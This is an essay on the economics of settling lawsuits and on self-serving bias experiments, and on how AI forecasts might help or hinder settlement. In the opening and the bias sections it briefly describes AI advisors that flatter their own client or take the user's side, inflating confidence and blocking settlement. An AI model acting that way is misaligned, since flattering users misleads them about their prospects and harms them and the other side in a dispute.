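# When Both Sides of a Dispute Use AI Advisors: Settlement, Shared Errors and Exploitation

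## How disputes settle and why settlement fails

People in lawsuits, workplace grievances and family quarrels increasingly ask AI systems how strong their case is, and often the other side does too. Both may use the same chatbot, or products built on similar models. There are three views of how this affects the dispute. One is that giving both sides the same forecast removes the disagreement that kept them from settling. Another is that both sides also receive the same errors. A third is that each advisor flatters its own client, so both sides enter negotiations more confident than they were before.

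Economists have a standard account of how people bargain over a lawsuit. In it, a plaintiff sues a defendant, and the two either settle or go to trial. In a settlement, the plaintiff drops the claim, usually in return for a payment. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without agreement although some deal might have left both sides better off. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, cites figures showing that over 96 percent of civil cases in US state courts, and almost 98 percent in federal courts, ended without a trial. Not all of these cases settled, since judges dismiss many cases or decide them on written motions. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often at 20 percent or lower elsewhere.

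The same account applies to disputes that will never reach a court, as long as something takes the place of the trial, such as a grievance panel or another year of not speaking. The amounts are harder to quantify, but each side still compares the terms on offer with what would happen if the talks failed.

### The settlement range

Suppose a court will award the plaintiff either a judgment of J or nothing. The plaintiff estimates their own chance of winning at pP, and the defendant estimates the plaintiff's chance at pD. A trial would cost the plaintiff cP and the defendant cD, and each side pays its own costs whatever the result, as is usual in America. Both sides care only about how much money they can expect to gain or lose on average.

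A plaintiff who goes to trial expects to come away with pP × J − cP, and so will accept nothing less than that. The defendant expects to lose pD × J + cD and will pay nothing more. The payments between those two figures, which both sides prefer to a trial, are the settlement range. It exists when

pP × J − cP ≤ pD × J + cD,

which rearranges to

(pP − pD)J ≤ cP + cD.

The forecast gap, pP − pD, is the plaintiff's estimate minus the defendant's. Multiplying it by J converts it to dollars. The right side is the joint costs, the total that the two parties would spend on a trial and would save by settling. A deal is possible as long as the forecast gap in dollars is no larger than the joint costs.

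Two sides dispute a $100,000 claim, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. The plaintiff believes the plaintiff's chance of winning is 0.7, and the defendant believes it is 0.4. The plaintiff wants at least $60,000 and the defendant offers at most $50,000. They don't settle because their estimates of the expected award differ by $30,000, which is more than the $20,000 they would together save by avoiding a trial. If both believed the chance was 0.5, the plaintiff would accept anything above $40,000 and the defendant would pay anything up to $60,000, so any payment in between would leave both better off than a trial.

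Where in the range they end up depends on bargaining skill and patience, which the model leaves out. A common convention is to split the gain evenly. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, does this by setting the plaintiff's gain over going to trial equal to the defendant's, which gives a payment of

½(pP + pD)J + ½(cD − cP).

This is the midpoint of the settlement range. If both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.5 and their costs are equal, the midpoint is $50,000. Whether they settle depends on the difference between their forecasts, while the payment depends on the average. If both sides believed the chance was 0.7 when it was 0.5, they would settle at $70,000, and the defendant would overpay by $20,000.

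As Shavell stresses, a plaintiff who is sure of winning asks for more, but a defendant who agrees will also pay more, so confidence alone does not lead to trial. Trial becomes more likely the more the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance. Higher stakes increase the dollar value of that difference. If $50,000 were at issue instead of $100,000, with the same costs, the plaintiff at 0.7 and the defendant at 0.4 would be $15,000 apart and could settle. Risk aversion also helps, since a certain payment spares both sides the gamble of a verdict.

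Whether a dispute settles also depends on who pays the legal costs. *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) compares the American rule with the British rule, under which the loser pays both sides' costs. Under the British rule, a side that is optimistic about winning expects the other to pay, so it sees less to save by settling. Suppose that in the $100,000 case the plaintiff puts the chance of a plaintiff win at 0.59 and the defendant puts it at 0.41. The gap is worth $18,000. Under the American rule they can still settle, because a trial would cost them $20,000 between them. Under the British rule each expects to pay only $8,200 in costs, or $16,400 together, so they go to trial. This comparison assumes that both sides expect the same award. If they don't, the British rule can leave room for a deal where the American rule does not.

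Shavell assumed that people settle whenever a settlement range exists. Klerman and Lee point out that this is much less obvious than the claim that people cannot settle without one. Mutual optimism can eliminate the range. Private information and a sense of unfairness can each prevent settlement even when a range exists.

### Mutual optimism

The plaintiff, at 0.7, and the defendant, at 0.4, are each optimistic relative to the other. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) notes that once the gap between them exceeds joint costs divided by J, here 0.2, no payment satisfies both, so no change in the rules of negotiation can help and going to court is sensible given their beliefs.

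This can happen even when neither side is biased. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) models each case as a point on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff and the defendant each observe that point with an independent random error. Sometimes each side errs in its own favour, and their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ. Close cases are the ones that go to trial, as Klerman and Lee show with a numerical example. If the plaintiff's reading falls exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff estimates a 50 percent chance of winning. A defendant whose reading is one standard deviation lower puts that chance at 16 percent, and the 34-point gap is enough for a trial in the $100,000 case. If both readings are two standard deviations lower, the estimates fall to 2.2 percent and 0.1 percent,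 and the case settles.

This model's results depend heavily on the errors being independent. Two people who rely on one source have correlated errors, meaning they are wrong on the same cases and in the same direction, so the gap between their estimates shrinks whether or not the source is right.

Real litigants are probably biased in their own favour too. Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, report a survey in which experienced American lawyers gave themselves, on average, a 63 percent chance of reaching their own minimum goal in a case set for trial. Only 55 percent reached it. Less experienced lawyers did about the same. The survey covered cases already headed for court, where one would expect more overconfidence, so it may overstate the bias in disputes generally. Laboratory experiments have measured this tendency to judge what is fair or likely in one's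 own favour, called self-serving bias, under more controlled conditions.

Advice can reduce mutual optimism directly by changing the parties' forecasts, which don't have to match for the case to settle. If only the defendant's forecast moves, from 0.4 to 0.5, the top offer rises to $60,000 and meets the plaintiff's demand. But if an advisor moves the plaintiff's forecast from 0.7 to 0.8, the demand rises to $70,000 and makes settlement harder. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, argues from a bargaining experiment that reducing uncertainty about what follows an impasse is more likely to increase settlements, because it leaves less room for optimism.

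Optimists also expect new evidence to prove them right, which gives them a reason to hold out until the other side has seen it. *Waiting to Persuade*, by Yildiz, sets out this mechanism in a general bargaining model. Vasserman and Yildiz apply it to lawsuits in which decisive public evidence may turn up before the trial. The two sides settle as soon as it does. Until then, they weigh the cost of waiting another day against the chance that the evidence will arrive. Suppose the forecast gap is 0.3 and proof for the plaintiff would produce a settlement of $100,000. A 1 percent chance of decisive evidence tomorrow is then worth about $300 to the pair, by their own inconsistent estimates, and they wait if the day costs them less than that. An AI forecast that both sides expected next month and would accept could plausibly delay a settlement in the same way.

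### Private information

Settlement can fail just because one side knows something relevant to the outcome that the other does not, as Bebchuk (1984) showed in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*. For example, a driver knows how fast the car was going, while the injured pedestrian can only guess. Shavell illustrates Bebchuk's model with an example.

The claim is again for $100,000, and a trial costs each side $10,000. The plaintiff faces one of three kinds of defendant and cannot tell which. Ten percent of defendants would certainly lose at trial, 60 percent would lose with probability 0.5, and 30 percent would lose with probability 0.2. They would pay up to $110,000, $60,000 and $30,000 respectively to avoid a trial. The plaintiff makes a single demand, which the defendant accepts or rejects.

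| Plaintiff's demand | Share of defendants who accept | Plaintiff's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 100% | $30,000 |
| $60,000 | 70% | $45,000 |
| $110,000 | 10% | $38,000 |

The plaintiff's best demand is $60,000, and the 30 percent of defendants with the strongest cases refuse it and go to trial. Each of those cases has a settlement range, from $10,000 to $30,000. The plaintiff's demand misses that range, though it is sensible, because the plaintiff doesn't know how strong each defendant's case is.

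Nobody in this example holds a mistaken belief. The plaintiff's chance of winning, averaged over the three kinds of defendant, is 46 percent, and an AI system that had read everything on the public record could only report that figure. The plaintiff would still demand $60,000, and 30 percent of cases would still go to trial. Disclosure that the plaintiff can check would help, because a defendant who could prove they were the strongest kind would face a lower demand. Court rules that force the two sides to exchange documents work this way. People often have reason to share information voluntarily too, though Shavell notes that they may withhold a legal argument to surprise the other side at trial.

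Bargaining under private information also affects which cases reach trial. According to *Settlement* (2012), a survey chapter in an encyclopedia of law and economics, claims with lower true damages tend to settle, while those with higher damages may go to court. In Shavell's example, the defendant knows more than the plaintiff, and the weak claims go to trial instead. Medical malpractice fits that pattern. Klerman and Lee describe a study by Studdert and Mello in which experts reviewed claim files and judged whether the doctor had made an error. Trials resolved 10 percent of the claims where they found an error and 23 percent of those where they did not.

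Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that there is a limit to how far a better procedure can solve this problem. In their model, a seller owns an object that a buyer may want, and each knows only their own valuation. The valuations are independent, every value within each person's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider puts in money or someone takes part at an expected loss. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so seven in every sixteen worthwhile trades don't happen.

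A settlement loosely resembles such a sale, with the plaintiff selling the claim to the defendant. But both sides' valuations of the claim depend on the same verdict, so they are not independent, and saving costs usually gives both sides a reason to settle. The theorem is better read as a warning about the limits of what procedure can achieve than as a result about lawsuits. In many suits, each side knows something the other does not. Klerman, Lee and Liu model this case in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* and find that close cases are still more likely to go to trial, much as Priest and Klein had concluded.

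### Terms that seem unfair

People also turn down deals they know are better for them than no deal. Suppose both sides of the $100,000 case put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.5, so a trial is worth $40,000 on average to the plaintiff after costs. If the defendant offers $42,000, a plaintiff who thinks $55,000 is fair may still refuse, giving up $2,000 on average.

*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* (Colzani and Santos-Pinto, 2021) isolated something close to this by removing the trial. Half the students took an easy general knowledge quiz, which leads people to overrate themselves against others, and half took a hard one. The experimenters then paired the students and gave each pair ten minutes to divide a known sum, either 20 or 39 Swiss francs depending on how well the pair had done. If they didn't agree, both got nothing. About seven of 47 pairs (15 percent) failed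 to agree after the easy quiz, compared with two of 48 (4 percent) after the hard one. Students who had taken the easy quiz also disagreed more when asked what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division. Wrong forecasts of a verdict cannot explain the failures, because there was no verdict to forecast. But the numbers are small, and all the failures after the easy quiz came in pairs dividing the smaller sum.

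A better forecast of the verdict does little to persuade someone to settle if they already accept the forecast but dislike the terms. Advice would have to address the terms, perhaps by explaining how an outsider would see them or by suggesting something other than money, such as an apology. An advisor that confirms the client's feeling that they deserve more makes the client less willing to settle, even if it predicts the verdict perfectly.

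### Four ways for both sides to use AI

"Both sides use AI" can describe quite different situations, and they bear differently on these causes of impasse.

When both sides give the same model the same complaint and contract, their forecasts should nearly match, apart from random variation between runs and differences in how each person words the question. If both get 0.5 and believe it, they can settle anywhere from $40,000 to $60,000. But they do not yet have a common forecast, meaning one prediction that both see and know the other has seen. A defendant who doesn't know what the plaintiff read may still take a firm demand for a bluff. Any error in the model shifts both forecasts in the same direction, so it changes the settlement amount without causing a disagreement.

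It is probably closer to ordinary use for both sides to consult the same model but give it different files. Each person tells the story their own way and uploads their own papers, and the plaintiff may leave out a damaging email. The model can then give one side a forecast of 0.7 and the other 0.4, even if it favors neither user. The gap comes from private information, but each side can point to its forecast as what looks like an independent assessment.

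When the two sides use different models, the gap also depends on how far the models disagree about the same facts. Models from different companies may still have correlated errors if they learned from similar material.

*One system serving both.* A neutral intermediary is a person or AI system that serves both sides and represents neither. It can read both files, which no private advisor can, and show both sides the same forecast. It could also take a secret figure from each side and announce a deal at the midpoint whenever the defendant's figure is higher than the plaintiff's. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this split-the-difference procedure achieves the best possible result in their example of a buyer and a seller with valuations between 0 and 1. Even there, the seller usually asks for more than the object is worth to them and the buyer usually bids less than it is worth to them,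 so some worthwhile deals fail.

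## Experiments on self-serving bias and impasse

Two people can read the same case file and expect different verdicts depending on whether they read it as the plaintiff or the defendant. Much of the experimental evidence for this comes from a series of negotiation experiments that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and several co-authors ran in the 1990s, using a single lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides knew they had received the same evidence, so private information could not explain a difference between their predictions.

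### The motorcycle case

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the 1995 version of the experiment in detail. Participants played the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued the driver of a car for $100,000 after a collision. Each read 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. A Texas judge had read the same material and set an award of $30,560. The participants knew that the judge had decided, but not the amount.

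Before negotiating, participants wrote down what settlement they thought a neutral third party would consider fair, and guessed the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus, which gave them a reason to guess honestly.

They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes, both sides submitted sealed offers at the same time. If the defendant offered at least as much as the plaintiff asked for, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. If a pair still disagreed at the sixth exchange, after each side had paid $25,000 in fees, the experimenters imposed the judge's award. The real stakes were one ten-thousandth of these amounts. The defendant started with $10, and a $40,000 settlement moved $4 of it to the plaintiff.

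Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock published the first experiment with this case in 1993. McAdams (1998), in a survey of experiments in law and economics, reports that plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, on average, a gap of almost half the judge's award. The figures they considered fair were $17,709 apart. In Priest and Klein's model, each side's error is random, so the plaintiff's estimate should fall below the defendant's about as often as above it. In this experiment, the errors systematically favoured each person's own side.

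The pattern also appears beyond this accident. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) cites an exercise by Raiffa in which the median plaintiff put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.75 and the median defendant at 0.55. With a $100,000 claim and trial costs of $10,000 each, that gap would shrink the settlement range to a single figure, $65,000.

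Under the standard model, higher joint costs should make settlement easier, but when the researchers in the 1993 experiment varied the legal fees, the settlement rate did not change significantly. The gap between the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement predicted impasse slightly better than the gap between their forecasts. The researchers explained the result on fees by proposing that people judged fairness only on the merits of the accident, which legal fees do not affect.

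Pairs that reached impasse had larger gaps between their forecasts. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the case with 49 pairs of business students. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that did not. A pair that never settled would lose $50,000 in legal fees, so even a pair with a $41,800 gap had a settlement range at the first exchange of offers. But each failed exchange cost the pair $10,000, so by the second exchange settling could save only $40,000, and a pair with a $41,800 gap no longer had a range. Tough opening offers could therefore eliminate a settlement range that existed at the start.

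### Does the bias cause impasse?

Stubbornness could also explain the link between forecasts and impasse. Stubborn people might both predict verdicts in their own favour and refuse reasonable offers, in which case correcting their forecasts would not help them settle. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, tested this by varying when people learned which side they were on.

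The participants were graduate students in business, law and public policy. Some learned their role before they read the file, made their predictions and negotiated. The others read the file and made their predictions first, and learned their role just before the negotiation began. Everyone had the same evidence and faced the same incentives once the bargaining started. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they had already made.

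McAdams reports that 72 percent of pairs settled when people learned their role before reading, compared with 94 percent when they learned it afterwards. Because the experimenters controlled the timing, differences in personality are an unlikely explanation for the gap. According to Autor, the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for differences in the two sides' perceptions, as one would expect if biased reading was the cause.

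Unlike the other group, people who learned their role late had already written down a neutral estimate of the award, and may have felt committed to it. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from writing the estimate, and not just from reading the file before knowing their side.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in a laboratory. People again settled less often when they knew their role before reading, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well each hypothesis fits the data, put most of the weight on there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful, because the results pointed the same way and the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for all of the observed effect. This is a generous reading; the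 direction is plausible and fits the other experiments, but the original difference of 22 percentage points is probably too large.

### Fairness and strikes

In a lawsuit, a biased forecast is hard to separate from a biased sense of fairness, because people tend to think a judge will do what is fair. Thompson and Loewenstein avoided this problem by studying pay disputes without a judge, and Colzani and Santos-Pinto later avoided it by also studying disputes without one.

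In the first experiment, 21 pairs of business students negotiated the hourly wage at a small steel company. Both sides read the same five-page description and then exchanged written offers, with each exchange counting as a day. A strike began after two days without agreement, and its daily cost rose as it went on. Before negotiating, the students wrote down what a neutral third party would call a fair wage. Those playing the union said $10.61 on average, and those playing management said $10.46.

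Those 15 cents were worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. A seven-day strike, about the average length, cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000. Each additional 10 cents of disagreement between a pair about the fair wage was associated with a strike about 1.4 days longer. This disagreement accounted for about a quarter of the variation in strike length.

In the second experiment, 180 participants bargained in pairs over teachers' salaries between $24,000 and $26,000. Everyone could see what each settlement and each day of striking would cost both sides. Only four of the 90 pairs avoided a strike, and the average strike lasted almost ten days. When participants gave their view of a fair salary before negotiating, the two sides were about $355 apart. Among those asked afterwards, the gap was $170, and it no longer predicted how long the strike had lasted. Negotiating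 may have moderated people's views, or they may have come to see whatever they settled for as fair.

Half of the pairs also read about the previous year's events in the school district. Some of these favoured the teachers, such as larger classes, and some favoured the school board, such as free day care for teachers' children. Although a separate group of readers had judged the text balanced, teachers who read it thought a fair salary was $25,273, compared with $25,122 for teachers who did not. The board's view did not change significantly. Of the pairs who read the text, 22 percent settled at the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43 percent of the other pairs.

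In Thompson and Loewenstein's data, the background text changed what the teachers considered fair, and greater disagreement about fairness was associated with longer strikes. But pairs who read the text did not strike for longer than pairs who did not. The data therefore only partly support their conclusion that more information can make a dispute worse, even when it is neutral and both sides share it.

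Selective memory may be one reason why balanced information pushes people apart. After the negotiation in Thompson and Loewenstein's experiment, participants recalled an average of 4.18 facts that supported their own side and 3.52 that supported the other, and rated both kinds as equally important. Hippel and Hoeppner instead traced the effect to how people weighed arguments. Both results can be right, because Thompson and Loewenstein asked only about facts that participants still remembered, and participants may have left out facts they had dismissed while reading.

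Evidence from real negotiations is scarcer. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that the two carried out with Wang in Pennsylvania, where teachers could legally strike. They surveyed representatives of teachers' unions and school boards about which other districts they considered comparable with their own. Negotiators often argue about pay by pointing to similar employers, and they can usually choose, to some extent, which ones count as similar. Babcock and Loewenstein report that the study found a self-serving bias in judgments of fairness and that this bias affected strikes.

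As Autor points out, this was a survey, not an experiment. Union and board representatives may have given answers that suited their bargaining position, and something else about a district, such as a history of bad relations, could have caused both the strikes and the disagreement about which neighbours are comparable. Strikes were also uncommon. A union representative told Education Week (1991) that more than 90 percent of the union's local branches in Pennsylvania settled before striking. The study is useful mainly because it found the same pattern among people who negotiate over real salaries.

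### Would lawyers do better?

Most of these experiments used students bargaining for a few dollars or for course grades. The motorcycle case also leaves out some features of real disputes. An insurance company may refuse a good settlement to discourage other claims, and a lawyer's interests may differ from the client's. A professional with no personal stake might also read the evidence more neutrally than a party would.

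Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested this with 391 students at two leading American law schools. In each group of three, one student argued for the government in an insider-trading case, one argued for the defendant, and one acted as a Supreme Court justice. In most semesters the students learned their roles in class, spent 15 to 30 minutes reading roughly 1,200 words of material, and argued for ten minutes. They then predicted anonymously who would win. About 50 percent of the government's advocates expected the government to win, compared with 20 percent of the defendant's advocates and 40 percent of the justices.

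The bias appeared in less than an hour, on a question of law, among people who gained nothing if their side won. It was no larger in the one semester when students had known their roles for five days. As Spamann notes, a difference of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70 percent of the students being unbiased, so the average may hide a minority who were strongly affected by their role. The students predicted an outcome but did not negotiate, so the experiment cannot show how often such a bias would cause an impasse.

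Spamann also cites a study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues in which practising lawyers' predictions leaned towards their own clients. On its own, this is weak evidence that the role causes the bias, because lawyers partly choose which side to represent. Someone who already thinks injured people usually deserve compensation may choose to work for plaintiffs. Experiments that randomly assign roles rule out this explanation, but their participants were students.

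Experience may not correct self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues argue that litigants would notice a pattern only after repeatedly going to trial and doing worse than they expected. Even then, they might blame unfair judges rather than their own predictions. Since most cases never reach a verdict, few people would get that much feedback.

The bias seems to be sincere rather than a bargaining pose. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants gave their own verdicts after learning that the judge had already decided the case, and the verdicts still leaned towards their assigned roles. Spamann adds that in Engel and Glockner's work the bias persisted after people gave up their roles and had no motive to favour one side, which is why Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias". This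 matters for advice because a person who wants an accurate forecast may be unable to produce one by trying to be fair.

### Facing the other side's case

Babcock and colleagues report that in their earlier research, telling disputants about self-serving bias reduced neither the bias nor the number of impasses. People came to expect the bias in their opponent but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Such a warning could even give someone another reason to dismiss what the other side says.

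In two semesters, Spamann had half of the students read a message before making their prediction. It said that their role as advocates was over and asked for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides' advocates was 26 percentage points among students who saw the message and 31 points among students who learned their roles in class and did not see it. The message did not detectably narrow the gap, but only 51 advocates saw it, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

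Making people write down the case against themselves did work. In the 1997 experiment with the motorcycle case, Babcock and colleagues told about half of the pairs, after they had read the file, that disputants often overlook weaknesses in their position and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. They then asked these participants to list the weaknesses in their own case. Nobody showed the list to the other side.

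| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average joint legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average forecast gap | $21,783 | $4,676 |

After making their lists, the members of a pair still disagreed about the award, but the defendant's estimate was now the higher one about as often as the plaintiff's. The size of the gap between their estimates also no longer predicted how long they took to settle.

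The effects are large, but the experiment was small. Nine pairs failed to settle without the list and one failed with it, so a few different outcomes would have changed the percentages a lot. The students, who were on a negotiation course, may also have taken the instruction as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to be reasonable. Babcock and colleagues respond that the students' grades depended on how much money they won or lost, so they had a reason to bargain hard. The instruction combined a warning with a task, and the task is more likely to have caused the effects because warnings had failed before.

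Spamann mentions another method that worked with people who were not lawyers. Schweizer asked participants to estimate separately the probabilities used to calculate the overall chance, then showed them the result. This eliminated the bias in that experiment. Both methods make people consider specific parts of the case that they could otherwise ignore.

An advisor, whether a lawyer or an AI system, will not bring the two sides' forecasts together just by giving them the same documents, since participants in the motorcycle case had identical files and still disagreed. A general warning that the client may be overconfident is also unlikely to help. An advisor is more useful if it makes the client work through the other side's strongest points, and an AI model that takes the user's side would do the opposite. It is unclear from the experiment whether clients have to list these points themselves.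 Participants wrote their own lists, and a list written by an advisor might have less effect because it is easy to skim.

The 1995 experiment suggests another approach, which is to make the forecast before anyone takes a side. Babcock and colleagues concede that this is impractical for the parties, since people in a road accident know from the start whether they were the victim. But a client could describe the dispute to an advisor and ask for a forecast without saying which side they are on, although their wording and choice of documents might still reveal it.

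## The view that a common forecast brings settlement

People who cannot assess their own case impartially could rely on a forecast from a neutral source. If both sides accept it, their forecasts no longer differ. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett give the example of two parties who agree that the plaintiff has an 80 percent chance of winning $1 million. They would probably settle for about $800,000 and avoid the time, expense and risk of a trial.

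The forecast doesn't have to identify the winner. The defendant would have won one in five such cases at trial, but both sides still had good reason to settle when they did.

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, argue that forecasts available to both sides could bring earlier settlements at lower cost. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* raises the hope that less uncertainty would also make legal services cheaper and so help people who now go without them. Real disputes provide some support. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, found that personalised predictions doubled settlement rates in a Mexico City labour court under some conditions. Gans argues that a forecast can inform both sides even if only one buys it.

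### How one purchase informs both sides

Gans adds a company that sells AI forecasts to the standard account of settlement. In the model, the AI predicts the verdict perfectly. The company posts a price, and the two sides can settle before either buys a report. If they don't, each decides whether to buy one. A buyer learns the verdict in advance and can either keep the report private or prove to the other side what it contains. The two sides then negotiate again, and go to trial if that fails.

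Suppose the plaintiff in the $100,000 case buys a report. If it predicts a win, the plaintiff discloses it, and the parties settle at $100,000, the midpoint of the new settlement range. If it predicts a loss, the plaintiff keeps quiet. But the defendant knows that the plaintiff has a report and would have disclosed a good one, so the defendant can infer the result from the silence. The defendant refuses to pay, and the plaintiff drops the claim rather than spend $10,000 on a losing case. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the defendant buys the report, and none of these cases goes to trial.

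If both sides already put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.5, they would settle at $50,000 without the AI. A report would lead to a payment of $100,000 half the time and nothing the other half, which also averages $50,000, so neither side would pay for it.

When trial costs differ, the side with the higher costs gains from a report. Suppose a trial would cost the defendant $30,000 and the plaintiff $10,000. Without the AI, they would settle at $60,000, because the defendant has more to save. With a report, the defendant would pay either $110,000 or nothing, depending on the forecast. That averages $55,000, so the report is worth $5,000 to the defendant. Gans shows that nobody buys one, because the two sides can settle first and split what it would have cost. If the report costs $2,000, they settle at $56,000. The plaintiff gets $4,000 less because the defendant could have bought a report.

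Gans infers that AI companies would struggle to charge by the case and would sell subscriptions instead, as legal AI companies already do. Someone with a chatbot subscription pays little or nothing for one more question, so they have less reason to settle before asking. They may still prefer to settle without asking, since a cautious person might rather have a certain $50,000 than an even chance of $100,000 or nothing.

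The result changes when the two sides disagree. If the plaintiff puts their chance of winning at 0.7 and the defendant puts it at 0.4, they cannot settle without help. The plaintiff expects to gain $60,000 from a trial, but $70,000 if someone buys a report. The defendant expects to lose $50,000 at a trial, but $40,000 with a report. Each would therefore pay up to $10,000 for a report, because each expects it to confirm their own estimate. One of them will be disappointed, but the report removes the optimism that prevented a settlement, so the dispute ends without a trial.

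Some disagreement can make a report attractive even to two sides who would have settled without one. If their estimates are 0.55 and 0.45, they would settle at $50,000, but each expects a report to move the payment $5,000 in its favor.

Gans's proof does not cover these examples with equal trial costs. When costs are equal, both sides value the report equally and each would like the other to pay for it. The proof covers only cases where costs differ so much that the company earns more by selling to the keener side alone than to both. At 0.7 and 0.4, the plaintiff's costs would have to be more than five times the defendant's, or the defendant's more than eleven times the plaintiff's. Gans suggests that the two sides might buy a report together, but does not model this. The restriction to unequal costs probably matters little for chatbots, because their forecasts are so cheap that neither side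 gains much by waiting for the other to pay.

### When the forecast is imperfect or hard to trust

Gans expects the main results to hold if the forecast is imperfect, though demand would be lower and the two sides would no longer know each other's beliefs. But an imperfect forecast can leave enough disagreement to cause a trial.

Suppose both sides see a report that predicts whether the plaintiff will win, and each combines it with what they already believed. The plaintiff initially puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.7, and the defendant puts it at 0.4. The table updates both estimates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. The two sides can settle if the remaining gap between their estimates is worth no more than $20,000.

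| Accuracy of the report | Estimates after a predicted win | Gap | Estimates after a predicted loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 and 0.50 | $27,800 | 0.61 and 0.31 | $30,100 |
| 80% | 0.90 and 0.73 | $17,600 | 0.37 and 0.14 | $22,600 |
| 90% | 0.95 and 0.86 | $9,700 | 0.21 and 0.07 | $13,700 |
| 100% | 1 and 1 | $0 | 0 and 0 | $0 |

A report that is right 60 percent of the time hardly changes the gap. If it is right 80 percent of the time, the two sides can settle when it predicts a win but not when it predicts a loss.

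Even a weak forecast would make a deal possible if both sides replaced their own estimates with it, but the optimistic view needs only moderate trust in the AI. If the AI puts the plaintiff's chance at 0.5 and each side moves a third of the way towards that figure, the gap falls to $20,000 and a deal is just possible. However, a forecast of 0.5 is worse for each side than its own estimate, so each has a motive to find fault with it. Participants in the motorcycle experiments disagreed about a file that both sides had read, and disputants might disagree about a forecast too.

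It is also unclear how much a party should trust the AI's forecast. Someone who has merely been too optimistic should defer to a good forecast, but someone who knows an important fact that the AI does not should still give some weight to their own estimate. An outsider cannot easily tell the two apart.

A chatbot's answer is also easier to manipulate than the report in Gans's model. Besides leaving out damaging documents, the plaintiff can ask several times and disclose only the best answer. If random variation makes the answer favour the plaintiff half the time, five independent attempts will produce at least one favourable answer 31 times out of 32. The defendant then has little reason to believe the answer. The defendant can also infer less from silence, because a plaintiff with a weak case can usually find a favourable answer to show. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on the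 documents and the question, then running the model together.

The inference from silence also requires the defendant to know that the plaintiff has a forecast. In the model, each side can work this out from the posted price and the other's costs, but in practice people can consult a chatbot without anyone knowing. Suppose the defendant starts with an estimate of 0.5 and thinks there is an even chance that the plaintiff has consulted a perfect AI. Silence then lowers the estimate to 0.33 rather than to zero. If nine out of ten plaintiffs consult the AI, silence lowers it to 0.09. As more plaintiffs use AI, silence therefore lowers the defendant's estimate further, even when the plaintiff is silent only because they never consulted one.

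### Disagreements about law and about facts

Gans notes that the model leaves out private information. This limits the kinds of disagreement a forecast can resolve. AI is most useful when the two sides accept the same facts but disagree about how settled law applies to them, because earlier judgments show what courts have done with similar facts.

Casey and Niblett describe a cyclist, Pattie, who is hurt while avoiding a speeding car and sues a delivery company. The company is liable if the driver was its employee, but not if the driver was an independent contractor. Canadian courts decide this by weighing several factors, such as how much control the company had and whether the driver used their own car. An AI system could compare the case with earlier judgments and estimate an 80 percent chance that a court would find the driver to be an employee. If Pattie and the company were only guessing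 at how courts weigh those factors, both could use this figure to correct their forecasts.

But suppose the company and the driver disagree about how much control the company had in practice. Both have that information, but Pattie does not, and judgments about other drivers cannot settle the question. If both sides were asked to give the AI a common description, they would then disagree about what it should include.

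AI can help with some questions of fact. In Casey and Niblett's example, image recognition software reads a blurred licence plate in a photograph that both sides can examine, and finds an 80 percent chance that the car was the driver's. Software cannot analyse a conversation in this way if nobody recorded it.

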